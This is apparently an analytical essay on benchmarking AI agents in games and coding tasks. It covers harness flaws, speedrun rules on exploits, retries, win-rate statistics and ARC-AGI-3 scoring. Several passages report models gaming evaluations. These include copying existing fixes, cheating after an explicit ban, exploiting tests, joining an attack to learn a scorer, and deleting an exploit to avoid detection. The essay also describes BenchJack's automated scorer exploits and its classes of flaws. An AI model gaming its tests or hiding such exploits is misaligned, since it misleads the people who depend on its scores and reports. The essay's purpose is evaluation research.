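Looking things up isn't always cheating. In a computer graphics task, another agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it. Adams and colleagues are reluctant to dismiss this, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of software engineering.

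Cursor, which makes a programming tool, audited Claude Opus 4.8's results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. It found that the model had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed off the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of the original score, but closing the sources lowered it by only 14, so Opus could apparently have solved around three quarters of those tasks by itself. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost more, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. When a model copies an answer, its score is evidence that it can search, but not that it could have solved the problem itself.

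### Flaws in the harness

A faulty harness can give an agent information or powers that the rules don't mention. The score may still reflect some skill. For example, an agent that finds a complete map in a Pokémon harness skips the exploration but still has to win its battles. The map helps the agent as much as one the designers supplied on purpose, but nobody reading the score knows about it.

The people who submit an agent can also build a shortcut into its harness. The Terminal-Bench team lists several cases. OpenBlock's agent OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, and the company has apologised. QuantFlow's agent Pilot included the tests for each task, which the company called an accident. The team removed both from the leaderboard. A third agent, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several attempts it put a solution from the internet in that file.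 The team set the scores for those attempts to zero.

The Terminal-Bench team scores an attempt as zero if the model exploits a loophole, but takes down the whole submission if the submitter alters the benchmark or supplies information about particular tasks. This distinction is sensible because a model's use of a loophole is at least evidence about the model, while planted answers are evidence only about the submitter.

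### The scorer and its answers

An agent that can influence the scoring program may be able to score well without playing the game. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system for finding flaws that allow this before the agents under test do. BenchJack uses a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, search it for weaknesses and build an exploit that raises the score without doing the tasks. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

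Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing and other computer work. It reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit earned a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. The tenth, AgentBench, contains very different kinds of tasks, and the exploit did not work on all of them.

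The paper sorts the flaws into eight classes. The two behind most of the successful exploits are poor separation between the agent and the scorer, and a scorer that trusts results the agent could have altered. The other six are answers within the agent's reach, a scorer that runs code the agent wrote, a language model judge that the agent can sway, loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic and unnecessary permissions.

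The number of tasks each flaw affects matters more than the total of 219 flaws. Most affect either one task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects the whole benchmark can make its scores meaningless.

One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought it below 10% in those four and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld, though a different attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. In several of the other benchmarks, the agent and the scorer were too closely connected for a patch to help.

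The audit shows how high a score an agent could get by attacking the scorer, not how many published scores came from such attacks. Agents sometimes attack scorers without being asked. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the older models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited their tests in more than 30% of evaluation runs. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

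If an agent gets a high score by attacking the scorer, the score doesn't measure how well the agent plays. The attack may be good evidence that the agent can analyse and break software, which is a reason to record the attack as well as cancel the score.

### The speedrunners' line

Speedrunners generally accept, in at least some category, anything a player can do to an unmodified game with a controller, but they reject tampering. Speedrun.com's *Site Rules* forbid players to alter the game with outside tools, read its memory during a run or interfere with how the console reads a cartridge, unless a community makes an exception. Speed Demos Archive, another speedrunning site, bans modified consoles and cheat devices.

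Whether an exploit counts depends on how the player carries it out, not on how much it changes the game. Arbitrary code execution can take over a game completely and still count, because the player does it with the controller. Using a cheat device is tampering even if it changes only a single number.

The line has exceptions even in speedrunning. Players enter cheat codes with an ordinary controller, but speedrun.com bans them by default. In categories based on how much of the game a player completes, TASVideos requires the player to complete the content in actual play and won't accept a glitch that corrupts the game's own completion figures.

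| What a speedrunner might do | Usual rule | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger a glitch with the controller | Allowed in some categories | Trigger a glitch with legal moves |
| Use a bug that only the emulator has | TASVideos forbids it | Use a bug in the harness |
| Corrupt the game's completion figures | TASVideos doesn't count it | Make the scorer record a false finish |
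| Read the game's memory with a tool | Speedrun.com forbids it by default | Read game data that the harness was meant to hide |
| Alter the game | Speedrun.com forbids it by default | Edit the game's files |

These rules work well for an agent that can only press buttons or choose legal moves. The rule about emulator bugs is especially useful because it covers mistakes in the software around the game. If a published run on TASVideos turns out to depend on an emulator bug, a slower run that avoids the bug replaces it. A benchmark could do the same when someone finds a bug in its harness.

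TASVideos also has a class called Playground, which allows almost anything. Authors may use cheats, scripts or a modified emulator as long as they supply what other people need to reproduce the run. Benchmarks could use a similar class for results that are interesting but not comparable with the rest.

The distinction is much harder to apply when the agent's controller is a command line, or when the agent can run its own code, as GPT-6 Astra could in ARC Prize's test with custom tools. An agent might use a command line to make a move, write a simulator, read the game's source code or change the score. Rules that allow anything the controller can do would allow all four.

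It is better to judge a command by what it reads or changes. An agent that builds a simulator from its own observations is doing something like taking notes, although the simulator may help enough to justify a separate category. Reading the source code gives the agent rules it was supposed to discover. An agent that changes the game or the scorer is no longer taking the same test. Similarly, Speedrun.com lets communities permit item trackers and other displays, but these shouldn't tell runners anything they wouldn't otherwise know.

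The bot SWAGGINZZZ played an unmodified game on the public server. Its makers had modified only the copy on their own computers, and they joke that it won "completely legitimately". A rule against altering the official game would allow the win, but a rule against using outside information would not.

NetHack also has a case where it's unclear what belongs to the game. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (Thacker, 2026) describes an acquaintance who showed off newly found bugs in a "hacked run" nearly every year at Junethack, an annual tournament. Thacker wanted to do the same and had GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue look for a bug. Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash NetHack 5 at any moment. The trigger was in the terminal, the text window in which the game runs, not in the game's commands.

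The crash resembles a glitch because the game is unmodified and playing it requires a terminal anyway. But it also resembles tilting a cartridge, because the player disturbs the equipment without doing anything in the dungeon. Openly calling the attempt a hacked run avoids most of this difficulty, because nobody will then compare it with ordinary play.

### Why a legal exploit is still worth reporting

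A result can count under the rules even if the agent didn't do what people meant it to do, which matters to anyone who wants to use the agent for other work.

The CoastRunners agent learned only from its score and had no instruction to win the race, so its circling is evidence of a badly chosen score, not of disobedience. A language model can usually interpret an instruction to finish the race. If it circled for points after receiving one, that would be a much better reason to doubt that it follows instructions.

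The same exploit can therefore satisfy one request but not another. Skipping most of Ocarina of Time is fine if the agent was asked to finish as fast as possible, but not if it was asked to play through the story, even if leaderboard rules would allow the skip. A report of the exploit should include the instructions the agent received.

Adams and colleagues tested whether clearer instructions reduce cheating by adding a sentence to SWE-Bench Pro tasks that forbade using online solutions or copying from elsewhere in the project's history. They used a version of Poolside's model that was especially prone to such behaviour. The cheating decreased measurably but didn't stop. Unclear instructions can't explain the cheating that remained, because the added sentence explicitly prohibited it.

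The agents that kept cheating may just be poor at following instructions in general. Concealment is stronger evidence that an agent recognised an exploit as unwanted. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview that describes a model deleting its exploit after using it, to avoid detection.

Cursor's audit is a good example of how to report an exploit. It reports both that Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% with the shortcut closed and that the model used the shortcut in 63% of its successes when it was open. The score alone would hide how often the model copied, but a reader who saw only the 63% would think the model much less capable than it is.

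## Retries, saved states and search

An agent that can undo its mistakes has an easier game than one that can't, even if both follow the same rules on exploits. Tool-assisted speedrunners have the most freedom to undo mistakes, so their method helps to explain the advantage each kind of retry gives.

### How a tool-assisted speedrun is made

Someone making a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) pauses the game after every frame, usually a sixtieth of a second. They choose which buttons to hold for the next frame, advance to it and look at the result. Before a difficult jump, they make a saved state. If Mario lands two frames late, they load the state, press the jump button a little earlier and try again. They keep the inputs from the best try and move on to the next obstacle. The finished run contains only the inputs they kept, so viewers see none of the failed jumps.

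A saved state records more than a game's built-in save feature, which in Pokémon stores things like the player's location and team. It also records the numbers the game will use to decide the next chance event. In many games, loading the state and pressing the same buttons always gives the same result, but waiting a single frame first gives a different one. The author can therefore reload to get a luckier result as well as to correct a mistake.

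Suppose a game has 20 obstacles and a player gets past each one 80% of the time. If every failure means starting again from the beginning, the chance of finishing the game in one attempt is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1.2%. The player needs about 87 attempts on average, which include about 430 tries at individual obstacles. With a saved state before each obstacle, the same player needs only 25 tries on average. Saved states therefore reduce the play needed to finish by a factor of about 17, even though the player is no better at the game.

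TASVideos keeps these runs apart from live ones because a TAS shows how fast the game can be finished, while a live run shows how fast a person can finish it. The size of the gap depends on how time is measured. The NetHack run on TASVideos took only 59 fewer turns than the best unassisted win its makers knew of. But they expected the run to last less than ten minutes, while the fastest human wins they knew of took around an hour or more.

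A live runner's record may also be the best of thousands of attempts, and many runners practise hard sections from saved states. But a live runner can't join the first half of one attempt to the second half of another.

Agents also differ in how they can retry. In Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra had to carry on after the explosion destroyed its equipment. Other agents can restart the game but must then repeat the early stages. Some can return to a saved state partway through. An agent that edits a complete list of inputs can change one jump and leave the rest alone, although the change may stop the later inputs from working.

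### Go-Explore and the objection to saved states

AI researchers argued about saved states in 2018, when Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues announced Go-Explore, a program that plays Atari games. Its main test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a pyramid full of traps. Points are rare, and a program that presses buttons at random usually dies before it earns any, so it has nothing to learn from.

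Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It treats two screens as the same situation if they look alike after it shrinks them to coarse greyscale images. It then picks a situation from the archive, loads the saved state, and makes random moves from there. If it reaches somewhere new, or finds a better way to somewhere it has already been, it adds the result to the archive. A tool-assisted speedrunner works in much the same way, but uses judgement to choose which inputs to try.

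The resulting list of inputs works only if the game repeats itself exactly. In a second phase, the researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the best lists while random disturbances interfered with its play. According to their paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), the trained network averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly four times the previous best. It averaged more than 650,000 when the researchers gave the program extra information about the game, such as the character's position.

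Critics objected that other programs had learned without being able to return to a saved state. Many of those programs had also been trained and tested with sticky actions, the random repeats of the previous action that Machado and colleagues had recommended a few months earlier. The first Go-Explore results did not use sticky actions, so they were being compared with earlier scores achieved under different conditions.

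Ecoffet and colleagues replied that a benchmark should require randomness in the test but not necessarily in training. They argued that many practical problems come with a simulator, and that an engineer who trains a robot in simulation has no reason to give up the ability to reset the simulator. They tested the final networks with sticky actions. In *First return, then explore* (2021), they also built a version that plays its way back to an earlier situation instead of loading it.

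The reply answers the objection about the final score, because the trained network plays the test from beginning to end without saved states. The training still isn't comparable. A program that learned without resets solved a harder exploration problem, so a comparison of exploration should put the two in different categories. The reply also depends on the second phase, because reporting the score of the best input list would have meant reporting a TAS.

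### SpeedrunBench

In SpeedrunBench's offline tests, agents submit a list of inputs as their final result. Fujinuma and colleagues chose nine games: Super Mario Brothers, Super Mario Land, SuperTux, Pokémon Blue/Red, Tuxemon, Mario Kart 64, SuperTuxKart, the maze puzzle Astray and the strategy game Civilization I. Most tests cover only part of a game, such as the first level, the route to the first gym or the first ten turns of Civilization. Every model ran at its highest reasoning effort in the programming harness OpenCode.

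There are three settings. In ONLINE, the agent looks at the screen and chooses the next action or a short sequence of actions. In OFFLINE-SEED, it gets a complete list of inputs that reaches the goal and tries to make it faster. (The "seed" is this starting run, not a random-number seed.) In OFFLINE-SCRATCH, the agent has to write a working list by itself. In both offline settings, it normally submits one list per turn for 200 turns. After each submission, it learns whether the list reached the goal and how many frames that took, or how far it got before failing.

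The offline settings don't require the agent to see the screen or react quickly, so models without vision can take part. But the agent has to work out what went wrong in a run from very little feedback.

#### What 200 tries per turn change

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and at least one other model improved greatly on the SuperTux level when they could test up to 200 lists before each submission. The results from scratch, without those extra tests, may help explain the improvement.

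| Model | Slow starting run, one try per turn | Slow starting run, up to 200 tries per turn | From scratch, one try per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,847 | 1,918 |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 1,930 | 2,432 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 2,009 | 1,980 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,228 | Did not finish |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved 7,581 frames with the extra tries and 7,510 when it instead started without the slow run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better from scratch than with the extra tries. The main problem was therefore the starting run, which took 9,498 frames. With one try per turn, the models made small, safe edits, because an agent that changes a few inputs at a time will usually break a working route before it finds a different one. The extra tries let them leave the slow route.

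The starting run helped GLM 5.2, which never finished the level without one. Giving an agent a working solution can therefore make the task possible for one model but hinder another.

An earlier draft by Fujinuma and colleagues concluded that the number of tries per turn affects the outcome more than the choice of model. This is true when the models start from this slow run. The extra tries saved each model at least 6,600 frames, and the four models then finished within 381 frames of each other. The conclusion doesn't hold in general, because most of the gain disappears when the agent starts from scratch.

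The draft also reports different results for runs from scratch. In the draft, GLM 5.2 finished the level in 2,405 frames and Gemini 3.7 Flash never finished. In the October paper, Gemini finished in 1,951 frames and GLM 5.2 never finished. Either the set-up changed between the two versions or the result depends heavily on luck. Either way, one run per model is too few to rank the models.

On Super Mario Land, the extra tries cut GLM 5.2's result from 5,643 frames to 2,314, within 3% of the human reference. It tested about 220,000 lists over 114 hours, more than five times the 40,000 that 200 turns of 200 tries would allow, so the run apparently had a larger budget than the SuperTux ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,835 frames from scratch without the extra tries.

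Agents can sometimes get extra tries even when a benchmark withholds the scoring tool. In one version of the Astray test, the agents couldn't use the scorer but could read the game's files, so they could load the maze and try out routes in their own copy. To limit retries, a benchmark has to control access to the game as well as to the scorer.

#### Longer games and a faster starting run

The models achieved much less in the other games. In SuperTuxKart, they started with a 168-second lap driven by a bot, and none got below 165 seconds. In Civilization, none improved on the starting run in 100 turns.

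On Pokémon Blue, the starting run was Opus 5's ONLINE run. Opus 5 had lost all its Pokémon twice, once in a forest and once in the gym, which caused large and obvious delays. In the earlier draft, Kimi K3 greatly improved the run by avoiding the defeat in the gym, but in the October paper, no model gained more than 1%.

The overall ranking uses the better of each model's two offline results, or the time of the run it was given if it never beat that run. Every model scores close to 395% of the human time on Pokémon, which is almost exactly what Opus 5's original run would score, so the ranking for that game mostly measures Opus 5's ONLINE play.

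Fujinuma and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a full tool-assisted run of Super Mario Brothers, and in 200 turns the model cut three of its 18,834 frames. An agent that combined two fast runs produced one 26 frames shorter than the faster of them. The researchers call these starting runs near-optimal, but that is doubtful for the first one, which dates from 2003 and which TASVideos has since replaced. Its listed time is 5 minutes 15.65 seconds, about 21 seconds slower than Niftski's live record. Timing may start at different moments in the two runs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Saving three frames shows that the model could edit a long list of inputs without breaking the run, but not that it could improve on the best modern runs.

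#### Tool-assisted agents against live players

All the human reference times come from live runs, so an offline agent that beat one would only do what people expect of a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS).

The agents' failure to match the human times is more informative, because they could choose the input for every frame. The best model averaged more than twice the human time.

The mismatch matters more in some games than in others. In Super Mario Bros., players have come within two frames of a perfect time, so comparing an agent with the live record is almost the same as comparing it with the best TAS. SuperTux has had far less attention from speedrunners, so a good TAS might be much faster than the live record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's time was about two seconds slower than that record, and it could be well over two seconds slower than the best possible time.

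Two of the reference times have other problems. The Super Mario Land time comes from the first level of a full-game run, where a player may take fewer risks than when racing that level alone. The human record in Mario Kart 64 uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, while every model drove the normal course, which speedrunners rank in a separate category.

In the ONLINE setting, the mismatch favours the humans, because the record is the best of many attempts by many players, while the Pokémon results show one run for each model. It would be fairer to compare a model's average with a typical run by an experienced player, or its best run, after a similar amount of practice, with the record.

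#### Pokémon and Tuxemon

The offline tests also compared Pokémon with the little-known Tuxemon, and the models' rankings on the two games were almost unrelated. The largest gains were on Tuxemon, where GLM 5.3 shortened the 105,400-frame starting run by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%. If the models had benefited from remembering Pokémon routes, one might expect larger gains on Pokémon.

This doesn't rule out contamination. An agent in this setting needs to know which button to press on frame 61,250, and a model can't learn that from a guide that tells players where to go. The two starting runs may also have wasted time in different ways. A better test would use the ONLINE setting, where knowing the way to the gym should save a lot of time.

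### Two NetHack results

In autumn 2026 two AI systems beat NetHack under nearly opposite conditions. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September on Hardfought, a public server. As far as Kenny could determine, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. In November, Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis reported that their system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds.

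#### GPT-6 Astra on a public server

Astra played NetHack 3.6.7 through a terminal as a dwarven Valkyrie, a strong fighter. Because the server ran the game, Astra couldn't return to a saved state after dying. It nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 turns.

Astra built the harness itself. Kenny, who had believed in January that a model would need a carefully handmade harness to win, neither wrote nor read any of the code. Astra's harness could send several actions at once, used programs for tedious tasks and kept its memory in files. The run is therefore evidence of Astra's programming ability as well as its play.

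Astra also had access to NetHack's source code, so it could look up exactly what a monster does or how likely a prayer is to work. This therefore didn't test whether it could discover the rules. But unlike the bot SWAGGINZZZ, Astra didn't know what was coming, because the code doesn't reveal what is behind the next door.

Astra played at the pace of a well-informed human player. According to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*, most first wins take 50,000 to 100,000 turns, a careful player who has read up on the game can win in under 50,000, and a win counts as fast if it takes fewer than about 20,000.

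The win shows that Astra can finish NetHack without undoing mistakes or knowing the future, but it is little evidence of how often Astra would win. Astra also came close on its first attempt, which suggests that the win wasn't due only to a lucky seed, though three games with one character are too few to be sure.

#### Antithesis's search

Antithesis makes a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to find bugs. The fuzzer runs the program so that the same inputs always produce the same result, which lets it return to any earlier moment and try different inputs from there.

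Antithesis' *What's the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* explains how this works in an old action game. The system picks a promising state that it has already reached, adds a few random button presses to the inputs that led there, checks the new states and picks again. It got past the enemies and bosses easily but got stuck at a set of crushing machines. Antithesis' *tetris quest* describes how one fuzzer ran 32 copies of another game at once. Engineers then turned the inputs it found into an emulator movie and played it back, as a TAS author would.

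Random key presses alone would have almost no chance of beating a game as long as NetHack. Ryan and colleagues describe their system as a way to specify part of a task and let the search fill in the rest, and they credit capable AI agents with helping the system beat the game. Some of the strategy therefore comes from whoever writes the specification.

The 80% is the share of seeds for which the search found a winning path, not the share of attempts that won. The search may die any number of times before it finds that path, and each of those deaths would have ended Astra's game. If a potion is poisonous, the system can go back and avoid drinking it. The path solves one particular dungeon, and the same keystrokes would soon fail in another.

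The five-minute limit measures how long a person waits for the answer. The system may play for longer than that in total, since it may run many copies of the game in parallel. Ryan and colleagues give a median of under two minutes, but only for the seeds on which the search succeeded. If the search solves 80% of seeds within the limit, that median is the time by which it has solved 40% of all seeds. The median over all seeds is the time by which it has solved 50%, which must be longer.

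The search is still a considerable achievement. It shows that most NetHack dungeons have a winning route that a computer can find quickly, and it works on far more seeds than any earlier attempt. For testing software, it is more useful than a player who wins one game in three. But its 80% can't be compared with Astra's one win in three, because the search can check how each choice turns out before committing to it. A fair comparison would give both systems new seeds, one life and no way to look ahead in the real game.

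A program can search ahead without knowing what will happen. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a program that searches up to 262,000 positions per move in Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player fights through a tower and starts over after dying. The program doesn't know the game's seed, so it has to choose a move that works well across the possible outcomes. It won 90 of 100 games with one character at the highest difficulty. This is a true win rate because each game was a single attempt.

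### How many runs a claim needs

If an agent wins a game with probability p, the chance that it wins at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that wins 10% of its games has a 27% chance of at least one win in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. One that wins only 1% of its games has an 87% chance of at least one win in 200 attempts. A video of a win therefore shows little about the agent unless the agent's developers also report the number of attempts.

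The formula assumes that all attempts have the same chance of success and don't affect each other. If the agent keeps notes from its failures or improves its harness, as Astra may have done between its NetHack games, later attempts have a better chance. Retries can also help less than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent always wins half the games in a benchmark and never wins the others. Its average is 50%, and the formula predicts 87.5% with three attempts at each game, but the result would still be 50%, because retries raise a score only on games where the outcome varies.

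To estimate p, one can ask which values fit the observed result reasonably well. For one win in three attempts, the lower limit of the usual 95% interval is the value at which one or more wins would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − (1 − p)^3 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.8%

The upper limit is the value at which one win or none would have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 = 0.025, so p ≈ 91%

Astra's record on Hardfought is therefore consistent with a win rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. If the attempts stopped because Astra had won, the number of attempts was not fixed in advance, so the upper limit falls to 84%. The lower limit stays the same.

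A few failed attempts don't show that a model can't win. An agent that loses all three of its games could still have a true win rate as high as 71%.

One well-documented win is enough to support the claim that an agent can win, which is all Kenny's title asserts. The claim that it usually wins needs more evidence. Five wins in five games give a lower confidence limit of only 48% on its win rate, and six wins in six games raise that limit above 50%.

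*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) takes the better approach of reporting win rates. Chen's benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, SpireClimb, covers Slay the Spire and its sequel at several difficulty settings. The best models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though a few months earlier they could barely win at all. Someone watching a highlight video from the hardest setting could see a model win without learning that it loses four games out of five. Having several settings also keeps the benchmark useful after models master the easiest one.

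A win rate is more precise when it is based on more games. An agent that wins 4 of 20 games has a win rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%. If it wins 20 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to 13% to 29%. Comparing two agents takes even more games. If their true win rates are 10% and 20%, each needs to play about 200 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

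Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* also used repeated games, with 171 matches of the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War between AI agents. Each system played 18 matches. These totals fit a tournament of 19 systems in which every pair met once.

| Agent and game | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, NetHack | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| Claude Fable, Brood War | 15 of 18 | 83% | 59% to 96% |
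| GPT-6 Astra at its highest tested effort, Brood War | 18 of 18 | 100% | 81% to 100% |
| Amber Eye, Slay the Spire | 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

Astra's perfect record in Brood War is good evidence that it was among the strongest in the field, but its three-game lead over Claude Fable could be luck. Win rates also depend on the opponents. Swerdlow found that no model played above beginner level, so Astra won 100% of its games against other weak players, whereas a 20% win rate in SpireClimb requires beating the game at its hardest setting.

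Smaller differences in the results table are even weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 games at medium effort, 12 at low and 11 at the highest setting. Swerdlow suggests that lower effort may sometimes have helped because the game doesn't wait while a model thinks. This is plausible, but a difference of two games in 18 is too small to support it, and Astra won more games at higher effort, with 14 at low, 16 at medium and 18 at the highest setting.

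## Counting time, actions and cost

In Brood War, the opponent keeps building while a model thinks. Most harnesses pause the game instead, so a model can think for an hour without adding to its game time. An agent can therefore finish quickly in game time but slowly in real time. Speedrunners have a similar problem and use three main clocks.

### The speedrunners' clocks

*Real time* runs from a defined start to a defined end without stopping. In Super Mario Bros., according to TASVideos, it starts when the number 400 appears in the top right corner and ends when all the moving figures vanish after Mario touches the final axe.

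Real time depends on the player's hardware as well as how well they play. *Guidelines on "Time without Loads"*, written for players of Horizon Zero Dawn, explains that a fast PC or a console with a solid-state drive gets through loading screens sooner. A player with cheaper equipment could play better and still lose. Timing a run from video also adds some uncertainty. *Timing Runs*, a guide on speedrun.com, points out that recording, uploading and downloading can each change the frames that a moderator counts.

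*In-game time* comes from the game's own timer, which makes results from different machines easier to compare. But players optimise whatever the timer measures. In Sonic the Hedgehog, they aim for the fastest time in each stage, even though a faster stage usually earns a larger bonus that takes longer to count up on screen. In a game discussed in *In-game time vs Real Time Pros and Cons*, players could save a few seconds of in-game time by watching whole cutscenes instead of skipping them.

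*Time without loads* is real time minus the loading screens. It removes most of the hardware advantage and still discourages players from sitting through cutscenes, but somebody has to decide what counts as loading. In Horizon Zero Dawn, the obvious loading screens show "Loading...", but the game also loads during four early cutscenes. Moderators also have to measure every load. Under an older guide, *Explanation of manual retiming*, they subtract nothing for a load that a faulty video skips entirely. This adds a little to the player's time and ensures that nobody gains from a bad recording.

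TASVideos times tool-assisted runs by its own convention, from switching on the console to the last input. An author can therefore get a shorter time by pressing the last button early and letting the game finish by itself. Comparing a tool-assisted run with a live record requires timing both by the same rule.

### The agent's clocks

When benchmarks pause the game while a model thinks, it is usually because models answer so slowly that the situation would change before they acted. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had this problem when the games in *VideoGameBench* ran in real time, so they also made a Lite version that pauses. The best models completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite version.

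The second figure is about three times the first, but it is an average over three games rather than ten. In the full version, the best models' only success was one checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8% of that game. That checkpoint alone gives an average of 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three, so pausing may not have helped these 2025 models at all.

Stopping the clock while a model thinks is like subtracting loading screens from a speedrun, since both keep slow machines from affecting the result. But a speedrunner can't act during a loading screen, whereas a model's thinking is part of how it plays. A clock that leaves out thinking is suitable for testing plans, but it is a poor measure of how long a person would wait for the result.

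Claude Opus 5's run to the first Pokémon badge in SpeedrunBench took 160,021 frames. To convert this to minutes, one needs the Game Boy's frame rate. A run by CasualPokePlayer (2026), in *Submission #10176*, lasted 44,284 frames, or 12 minutes 20.368 seconds, which is about 59.8 frames per second. So:

160,021 frames ÷ 59.8 frames per second ≈ 2,676 seconds ≈ 45 minutes

Fujinuma and colleagues define a game so that each action advances it by one frame, so Opus 5's time of 45 minutes would be the same whether it spent two hours or two hundred choosing its actions. The human record of 40,435 frames, about 11 minutes, includes all the player's thinking during the run. The agent's time is four times the human's even without its thinking, so the gap in elapsed time must be larger.

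| Clock | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Game frames | Time that passes in the game | Thinking while the game is paused |
| Button presses | Inputs to the game | Waiting, and how long each press lasts |
| Model calls | How often the harness asks the model for a decision | How much the agent does after each decision |
| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes | Differences in price between models and kinds of token |
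| Dollars | What the run costs at stated prices | The effect of price changes and discounts |
| Hours | How long somebody waits | The provider's speed and the number of copies running at once |

### Why steps are hard to compare

Many reports give a number of "steps", which usually means model calls or tool calls. In VideoGameBench, a model can use one response to press a key for a tenth of a second, press several keys in order, or hold a key for two seconds, and each of these could count as one step.

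Suppose a character has to walk 12 tiles to the right, and each tile takes 16 frames. A harness that allows one press per call needs 12 calls, while one that accepts a sequence of presses or provides a navigator needs only one. In every case the walk takes 192 frames, a little over three seconds. But if each call takes ten seconds, the first agent spends two minutes on calls and the others spend ten seconds.

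The ratio of GPT-5's step count to Claude's in Pokémon Red is therefore poor evidence about which model planned better. Counting frames would remove most of the problem, because a harness can't make the character walk faster by putting more button presses into one call. Frame counts would still not show whether the model or the navigator found the route.

Comparing models by tokens can also give a different result from comparing them by dollars. In the coding tests in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the two models cost about the same. On a broader set of tests, Astra scored the same as Sol and again used fewer tokens, but it cost more overall because of its higher price per token.

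Cost also depends on the kind of token. Astra's list price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input the provider had already stored. A million tokens could therefore cost $1 if they were all stored input, or $50 if they were all output. An agent that keeps rereading a long history may use far more tokens than one that writes long plans and still cost less.

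### How ARC-AGI-3 scores actions

In *ARC-AGI-3*, counting is simpler because the games are turn-based and every agent has the same small set of moves. The technical report gives this formula for a level:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here S is the level's score, h is the human baseline in actions, and a is the number of actions the agent took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, h / a is 0.5 and the score is 25%. An agent that takes 200 actions scores 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers 50% too generous a score for an agent that needed twice as many actions as people.

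The limit of 1.15 keeps one shortcut from dominating the result. Without it, an agent that used an exploit to finish a 20-action level in two actions would have a ratio of 10.

The score for a whole game is the smaller of two numbers:

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

E is the game's score, n is its number of levels, and k is the number the agent completed. S₁ to Sₙ are the level scores, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight because the first is a tutorial that a player may finish by luck. The benchmark score is the average of E over all the games.

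Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2, reduced to 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | None | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.63, and dividing by 15 gives 44%. The other number in the formula is 10 / 15, or 67%, so the agent gets the lower of the two, 44%.

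ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about the bonus for beating people. The printed equation squares 1.15, which allows a level score of 1.32, but *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum at 1.15. With the 1.15 maximum, the invented game scores 43%. The difference can matter more near the top of the scale. If an agent earns the full bonus on the first four levels, it can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% under the methodology page, or about 68% more under the equation. An agent can therefore score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described a score of 100% as requiring that.

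To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses five times the baseline on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, but that is true only for the level itself, where the agent could have earned at most 4%. The agent also loses the chance to play the remaining levels. An agent stopped on the third level of a five-level game misses the last two levels, which are worth 60% of the game's score, even if it had just worked out the rules and would have played them well.

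### Where the human baseline comes from

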